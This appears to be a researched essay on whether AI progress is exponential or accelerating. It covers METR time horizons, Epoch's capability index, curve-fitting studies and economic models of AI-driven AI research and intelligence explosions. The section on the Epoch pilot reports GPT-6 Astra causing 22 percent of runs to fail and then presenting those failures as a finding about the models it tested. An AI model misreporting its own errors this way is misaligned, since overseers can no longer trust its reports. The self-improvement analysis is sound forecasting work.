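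AI Impacts replies that one type of process often replaces another, so if unevenness regularly caused large discontinuities, history should contain more of them. It adds that people can usually combine a machine's strengths with their own. For example, cars will not suddenly become better at navigation when computers start driving them, because human drivers already use computers to navigate. AI Impacts concedes that this does not work for every strength. A human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that can't drive safely.

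The second reply fits current AI well. Mathematicians have used AI to prove theorems without waiting for a system that could also run an office. But the concession about speed seems important, because the work moves at a person's pace as long as a person has to check every few steps. Once the system overcomes its last weakness in a particular job, it can do that job at full machine speed, and the change in output could be much larger than the final improvement in skill.

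Today's leading models have uneven abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The gaps are more striking in physical work. In a November 2026 test described by Laurente-Ticong, nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, could make it play a toy piano. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes.

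The gaps in desk work are harder to spot. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks Epoch's staff do regularly, by the standards they apply to people. In October, the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable produced a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's graphic style. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment.

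*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general capabilities index with roughly equal scores. On the real work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by humans.

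A score of 65 percent does not mean that the job is 65 percent automated. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that Epoch would reject or send back all of this work if a human had submitted it. They expect people to hand over each task when AI meets the full standard for it. This had already happened with a basic chart-making task, which they removed from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. One research group's tasks are a small sample, but they show how an organization can automate gradually even though each task is handed over at a sharp threshold.

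### Has the move from narrow to general had a date?

If a sharp boundary separated narrow from general AI, observers in 2020 should have been able to say which side GPT-3 was on. Gary Grossman, writing in VentureBeat at the time, could not place it on either side. GPT-3 had too many skills for a narrow system, but most people agreed that it was not AGI. Grossman called it "transitional AI" and said the field had entered a "twilight zone" that might last a few years or several decades.

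Grossman also called GPT-3 a "step-change", and it could do a much wider range of tasks than most earlier systems. But it was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, so even steady improvement between the two could look sudden.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in November 2026, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. He writes that Fable 5.2's remaining gaps are no longer a matter of simple errors. When he told it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming public projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. This is much more than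 GPT-3 could have done, but far short of Byrnes's test of a billion-dollar company.

The move from narrow to general AI has no clear date, and it has already taken too long to count as a single jump. If generality means breadth, 2020 is a reasonable choice. If it means matching most experts at most computer tasks, 2026 is at least close. If it means doing every task as well as a person, the transition is unfinished, and its end date will depend on the last skill to reach human level.

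## Is measured AI progress exponential, faster than that, or levelling off?

AI progress has been roughly exponential on the measures that go back furthest, and the rate went up around 2024. These measures show no leveling off as of late 2026. It is much harder to tell whether the rate is still rising, because a growth rate that rose once looks almost the same as one that keeps rising for the first year or so.

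Most of the debate relies on two measures. METR's time horizon covers mainly software tasks, and Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on 170 tasks, ranging from small steps in everyday programming to machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks.

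For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that a task takes a person:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50 percent.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete about 28 percent of tasks that take a person 24 hours, and it would still fail 8 or 9 percent of five-minute tasks. So a horizon of nearly five hours does not mean a user can rely on the model for everything shorter.

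METR then plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

The human times are a weak point. METR averages the successful human attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is less sensitive to such an error because multiplying every human time by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its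 most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

### How Epoch combines benchmarks

No single benchmark can follow language models for long. Early models fail nearly every question on a hard test, and later models answer nearly every question on an easy one. Epoch's index gets around this with a method that Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assigns each model one ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a, so that

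expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The method finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best match all the known scores at once. Models scored on several tests link those tests together. If models A and B were both scored on an old test, and B and C were both scored on a new one, the method can compare A with C through B.

The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with chess ratings, each added point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, so a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam equates five points, as a rule of thumb, with one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success.

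In *General capability* (2026), Lewis argues that nobody can tell whether AI progress is exponential or levelling off without a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, but he argues that there is none for AI capability.

A claim that the horizon doubles every four months can be true or false without any agreed scale of intelligence, though the objection is fair when applied to vague talk of exponential growth. If several measures speed up at about the same time, a quirk in one scale can't explain why they all did.

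### From seven months to less than four

The time horizon has grown faster since METR first published it. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added new, harder tasks and estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

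| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | Since 2019 | about 7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software tasks, including new and harder ones | about 3.6 months |

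A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by ten.

Part of the change comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old collection of tasks and 131 days on the new one. It fell because the new collection lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. But the old collection also shows a speed-up, with a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 109 days since 2024.

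In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) re-estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI and found another possible distortion. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

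The leading models crossed this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. That may explain some of the speed-up after 2023, but it can't explain all of it, because the fast growth continued afterward. Between February and November 2025, the record horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 3.7 months.

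Since then the doubling time has not clearly shortened. The latest estimate, 3.6 months, is between METR's two January estimates, one for models since 2023 and the other for models since 2024. The tasks have changed too much for a close comparison, but if the growth rate had kept rising through 2026, the latest estimate should have been lower.

### Eight curves and four measures

The most careful comparison of possible curves is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models must write working machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The table shows what each curve would mean for the time horizon, with y as its logarithm and t as time.

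| Curve | Formula | What happens to the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Line with at most one break | The data determine where the break falls, if there is one | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Shrinks slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Shrinks steadily |
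| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Shrinks |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Shrinks ever faster in relative terms |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Shrinks to nothing by a finite date |

A curve with more adjustable numbers can usually fit past data more closely, even if it is useless for prediction. Epoch therefore tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. For the time horizon, the researchers first fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024 and measured the error in the curves' predictions for later models. Then they added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. Before starting, they had chosen the average error over the following six months as their main measure.

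They also tried four ways of choosing the data. One used only models that set a record, and another used all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, one of them smoothed so that more frequent model releases would not look like faster progress. All four led to broadly the same conclusions.

From 2023, progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index sped up instead of following a single straight line. Across these three, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted progress best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

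This is a one-time change of slope. Suppose that ordinary models' horizons doubled every eight months and reasoning models' horizons double every three. Growth speeds up sharply at the switch, but the doubling time then stays at three months, however capable the models become. For growth to stay faster than exponential, the doubling time would have to keep falling, to two months, then one, and so on. Once all the leading models are reasoning models, another change of slope would need a new cause.

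Epoch's result does not rule out runaway progress, because on each individual measure several of the steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. The division into two kinds of model is also untidy, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and more computing power per answer at about the same time. The two lines describe the last change in pace well, but they cannot predict the next one. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line, because there were no reasoning models to fit it to.

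WeirdML results showed no acceleration, as a single line fitted them best. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change of slope.

### Must the doubling time keep shrinking?

Some forecasters argue that time horizons have to grow faster than exponentially before general AI arrives. A system that can do any task people can do, however long, has an infinite horizon. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so horizons can become infinite only if the doublings speed up. A more practical version of the argument is that someone who can run a one-year project probably needs few new skills to run a two-year project, so later doublings should be easier than earlier ones.

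If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. These times add up to 4/0.1 = 40 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months.

| Time elapsed | Horizon if every doubling takes four months | Horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times the start | about 10 times |
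| 24 months | 64 times | about 415 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | about 3.8 million times |
| 40 months | about 1,000 times | infinite |

After one year, the two horizons differ by only about 30 percent. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so one year of such data would not be enough to tell the two curves apart. After two years, the horizons differ more than sixfold, which would be hard to miss.

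This kind of growth could plausibly occur if the error rate per step fell steadily to zero. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a task, the horizon in steps is about 0.69 divided by that error rate. Suppose the rate starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth of a percentage point each month. The horizon rises from 69 steps to 139 after five months and 693 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. If the error rate instead halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially and stays finite. The argument therefore depends on whether developers can eliminate mistakes or their lasting effects.

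Even if general AI requires an infinite time horizon, growth need only become faster than exponential at some point before it arrives, possibly in the last few months. General AI may not require an infinite horizon, since no person completes a task that takes a thousand years. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is eleven or twelve doublings from the 27 hours that the best public models reached in November 2026. At 3.6 months each, those doublings would take about three and a half years without further acceleration.

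Fithian's results also count against the practical version, at least for the task lengths METR has tested. If longer tasks needed fewer and fewer new skills, difficulty should rise more and more slowly as tasks get longer, but above 30 minutes it rises steadily. The easier doublings might still begin with tasks that take weeks or months.

The scenario *AI 2027* included a curve with shrinking doubling times, which showed a horizon of four hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August with a horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) took this as strong evidence against the curve. The commenter was right about 2025, since Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes in November. But according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. One result near the curve does not confirm its shape, but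 the evidence against it was weaker than it looked.

### An S-curve and a "jolt"

The opposite view is that the rapid growth is the steep middle of an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models and found that the curve had already passed its inflection point on June 6, 2025. They presented this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast.

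An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR estimated 94 and 109 minutes for the record-setting models just before and after that point, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that level before Ge and colleagues published their paper in February 2026. Their data ended with a model from November 19, 2025.

Ge and colleagues' curve fitted the past well partly because of how they measured the errors. They minimized squared errors in minutes, so a ten-minute error counted the same for a model with a five-minute horizon as for one with a three-hour horizon, and the few recent models with long horizons largely determined the curve's shape. METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the early models much more influence. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two methods were not comparable and that they had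 tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

They also proposed a second model, in which reasoning multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r).

Here b and r are S-curves for base ability and reasoning, and the γ's set how much each contributes. As in Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves, growth continues only while new breakthroughs keep arriving. Their fit put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. They expected this model to stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off.

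It turned out too low even before that date. A seven-month doubling time, starting from the last model in their data, gives a horizon of about five hours for spring 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview's measured horizon was roughly 16 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours and found no plateau.

The idea of successive waves has held up better than these dates. OpenAI has published figures for how well its base models predict text before any further training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi sees in them little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. If so, Ge and colleagues were right that base ability had stalled but wrong to treat the stall as a ceiling. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artifact,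 and OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, took the opposite position to Ge and colleagues. He proposed that the acceleration of AI progress is itself increasing, which he called a "jolt" (a positive third derivative of capability). He built a detector for jolts and tested it on artificial data, where it found 85 to 95 percent of the true ones and raised false alarms in 5 to 15 percent of the other cases. He did not apply it to real AI results, which he said would have to wait for suitable data.

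The criterion is also too easy to meet. The third derivative of e^(rt) is r³·e^(rt), which is positive whenever r is, so every growing exponential has a positive jolt. Orban notes that shrinking doubling times require more than a positive jolt. He also defines a normalized version, the third derivative times the capability, divided by the product of the first two derivatives. It equals 1 for any exponential and 3 for the simplest hyperbola, so testing for values above 1 would be more informative. Epoch's comparison came closer to addressing his question. It found acceleration on three measures, but a single change of slope was enough to describe it.

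### Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview looked to many people like the start of a takeoff. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement over the model's time horizon of roughly 16 hours, a figure that METR itself called noisy.

Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon was in line with the recent trend but ahead of the older one. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 320 minutes on METR's revised tasks four or five months earlier. Doubling every 89 days, as it has since 2024, the horizon would have grown to between 14 and 17 hours in that time. The older trend, with a doubling every 196 days, would have given eight or nine hours, which puts Mythos Preview five or six months ahead. That is far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity, though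 that threshold is hard to meet in such a fast-moving field.

The result was also near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reported a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and warned that the recent speed-up could be a statistical artifact. Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon falls well inside that interval.

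The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks seemed too easy only because METR asks for 50 percent success, and that many would still be hard for a model that had to succeed 80 or 95 percent of the time. He also pointed out that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on the broader ECI.

Marcus is right that the 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon, but it grew faster between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The 50 percent horizon roughly tripled, while the 80 percent horizon rose ninefold, from 27 minutes to four hours. Some of that rise may be noise, because the 27-minute figure comes from METR's older tasks and was unusually low for a model with such a long 50 percent horizon. Still, the results don't support the idea that models were only getting better at occasional lucky successes.

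If Mythos Preview was a single step up, growth should have returned to its earlier pace afterward. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit this description, but he rejects it because the unreleased models in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* point to a lasting increase in slope. The time horizon of public models rose only from about 16 to 27 hours between the spring and November, less than one doubling, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks and the first was very uncertain.

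### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

The measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where success is harder to verify.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists ways METR's tasks differ from ordinary work, most of which METR had already acknowledged. The tasks need no cooperation with others, few involve scarce resources, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He also objects that the human completion times came from a small, unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, since programming is itself a large occupation, but he is right that a trend in well-defined software tasks need not apply to other jobs.

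For its November report, METR added work that requires judgment, asking models to design new AI evaluations and grade philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models graded the arguments less well than people did. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the staff's view that none of the evaluations were useful. They suggest that models are improving at judgment too, but they are too coarse to show whether that improvement is exponential.

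Naam compares the benchmarks with work inside AI companies. Using data the companies published, he estimates that AI completes tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI 80 percent of the time. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected up to a tenfold gap, because an expert who already knows a project works much faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

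A constant gap would not change the shape of the curve, since dividing every horizon by 40 leaves the doubling time unchanged. But Naam finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's horizon on its own work rose much more slowly than METR's extrapolated trend. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is a reason to doubt that a 3.6-month doubling time applies to everyday research work.

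## Could AI that does AI research bend the curve?

AI has improved fastest at programming and machine-learning research, the skills AI companies need to build their next systems. If AI takes over that work, better systems could speed up research, and faster research could produce still better systems. But the remaining improvements get harder to find. The curve bends upward only if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty.

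### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom expressed the two effects as a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. By definition, the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so any prediction depends on assumptions about how the two change. If both stay constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. If optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Faster-than-exponential growth requires optimization power to grow faster than intelligence, or recalcitrance to fall.

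Bostrom thought that effort would rise and that difficulty would probably fall. *Superintelligence 6* explains that he expected human-level AI to attract more money and researchers, and the AI itself to supply most of the effort after the crossover. Difficulty might fall because a human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet, or because its owners could buy much more hardware for it. One of his example curves goes to infinity after 18 months, but MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critical review of Bostrom's book, quotes his remark that the equations are "intended for illustration only". He noted that difficulty could not stay constant as a system approached the physical limits of computing.

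The case for a fast takeoff is weak, according to the reading guide. Developers will probably have used up the easy improvements on the way to human level. Language models support this objection, since they were trained on much of the internet while they were still far less capable than people. More money may not help much either. Government funding for renewable energy research jumped around 1980, but this had little visible effect on several measures of the technology's progress.

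Feedback is also weak while a system contributes only a little to its own improvement. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spend half a percent of their working time on searches. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives barely any sooner.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He called this return k, after the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile. If k is below 1, self-improvement ends in a "fizzle". This could happen if every equal gain in performance takes ten times as much work as the last. If k is slightly above 1, he expected a "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. An "explosion" needs k well above 1. Yudkowsky thought this plausible because an AI could use its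 discoveries to enlarge or rewire its own brain, which people have never been able to do.

The first self-sustaining nuclear pile, built in Chicago in 1942, shows that a feedback loop's growth rate depends on its delay as well as its return. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation (k = 1.0006). About 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late, and without them k would have been below 1. The pile's output therefore doubled only every two minutes, which gave Enrico Fermi time to shut it down. If the neutrons released immediately had produced a k of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

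### When does the loop speed up?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

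The number of researchers doubles with each doubling, so progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. If each takes three times as many, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months.

Economists have a more general version, which Charles Jones published in 1995 as a model of innovation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

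dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β).

- A is the level of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- R is the research effort at a given moment.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ, between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as much effort brings twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, twice as much effort brings only 41 percent more, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
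- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ·R^λ·A^(−β). If the number of human researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as good does twice as much research. R then grows in step with A, and the growth rate becomes

δ·A^(λ−β), up to a constant factor.

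This rises with A only if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1. Growth is then hyperbolic, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows four cases in which the first doubling takes twelve months.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time until the curve goes to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 22 months | never |
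| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | the same | 12 months | never |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 6 months | about 15 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 29% shorter | 16 days | about 3.4 years |

Crossing the threshold can therefore be hard to notice. With r at 1.2, the growth rate takes seven and a half years to double, even though the curve is technically headed for infinity. The speed also depends on more than r. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the explosion takes about 29 years.

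An intelligence explosion need not follow once machines can design better machines, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. In the equation, if r is below 1, machines can do all the research and keep improving themselves, but each improvement takes longer than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with more detailed models and adds that r can change over time, so a period of acceleration need not last.

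### A sharp turn without an explosion

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Handing research over to AI could make it much shorter, because the chips that trained a system can then run a huge number of copies of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ.

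Forethought estimates that this larger workforce might cut the time it takes software efficiency to double from about six months to one or two. Suppose the first doubling takes a month, λ is 1 and r is only 0.7. The next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times more efficient in ten months, and progress would keep slowing. If r were 3 instead, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

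A sharp upward turn does not require r to be above 1. The sudden increase in research effort causes the turn, and r determines what happens afterward. Someone watching the first few months might not be able to tell a temporary burst from runaway growth.

The increase in research effort may not be sudden, though, because partial automation will probably have sped up research already. The first fully capable systems may also be very expensive to run. If a system needs a thousand seconds or more of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. That workforce would then grow as the software became cheaper to run.

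### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data before AI does all the research. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the growing effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty. The growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort then equals λ/β, which is r. This means r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

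| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, three estimates | 1.2, 1.26 and 1.4 | 0.4–3.6 across all three |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Learning from trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 | not given |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | very uncertain |

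The lowest computer-vision figure comes from a 2025 study by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. The figure for algorithms in general is an efficiency gain of 28 percent a year divided by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson themselves consider this second figure very rough.

Eth and Davidson raised their estimate above most of these numbers for two reasons. Better training methods combine with better ways of using a finished model, and new abilities add value that efficiency measures don't capture. They thought each of these might as much as double r, and settled on a range of about 1 to 4. Then they lowered it to about 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress took place while computing power was growing, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates gives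 only the higher range, but the lower one applies to a software explosion with fixed hardware.

The estimates already account for the objection that ideas get harder to find, which β measures. There is good evidence for this objection in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among those who think diminishing returns or other limits will prevent runaway progress. Supporters of the explosion argument reply that AI would supply the extra researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

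That condition is uncertain. Small differences in difficulty decide the result, and headcounts are a crude measure of research effort because they ignore how good the researchers are. r must also eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can run. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to be just above human level. The efficiency of the human brain suggests there is plenty of room for improvement.

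Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each gain in AI ability speeds up AI research, rather than using r. They estimate that one extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. They put the actual increase at roughly 9 percent per point since coding agents came out, though it has been rising.

### Two conditions instead of one

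Tadepalli objects that the standard model lets quantity replace quality without limit. In that model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work a unit of computing power produces on the tasks AI can do. A software explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

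If AI gets faster at its share of the tasks but doesn't learn to do more of them, the tasks left to humans limit how much research can speed up. If AI handles 90 percent of the tasks at unlimited speed, human researchers can give each remaining task ten times as much attention. In Tadepalli's main calibration, where plentiful work on some tasks partly compensates for scarce work on others, total research could then rise at most about 370-fold. If no such compensation is possible, the limit is tenfold.

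Now suppose that only capability improves, not efficiency. The same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so AI does less of each. The number of automated researchers stays the same while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows.

Each condition has its own version of r. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability return is the same number for the limit set by the human tasks. Both have to be above 1.

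For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given result has been falling. For capability, there is no complete list of AI research tasks, so the calculation starts from METR's time horizon. Judging by how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs a human. With growth rates in continuous terms, where 0.69 means doubling every year, the calculations are:

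- Efficiency return: 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07
- Capability return: (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = 3.45, before rounding the inputs

In the first line, 0.92 is the growth rate of efficiency and 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories. In the second, 1.93 is the growth rate of the time horizon, and 0.46 is the share of that growth that comes from software rather than extra computing power. The factor 1.31 converts longer horizons into automated work, and 0.61 measures how far one research task can substitute for another.

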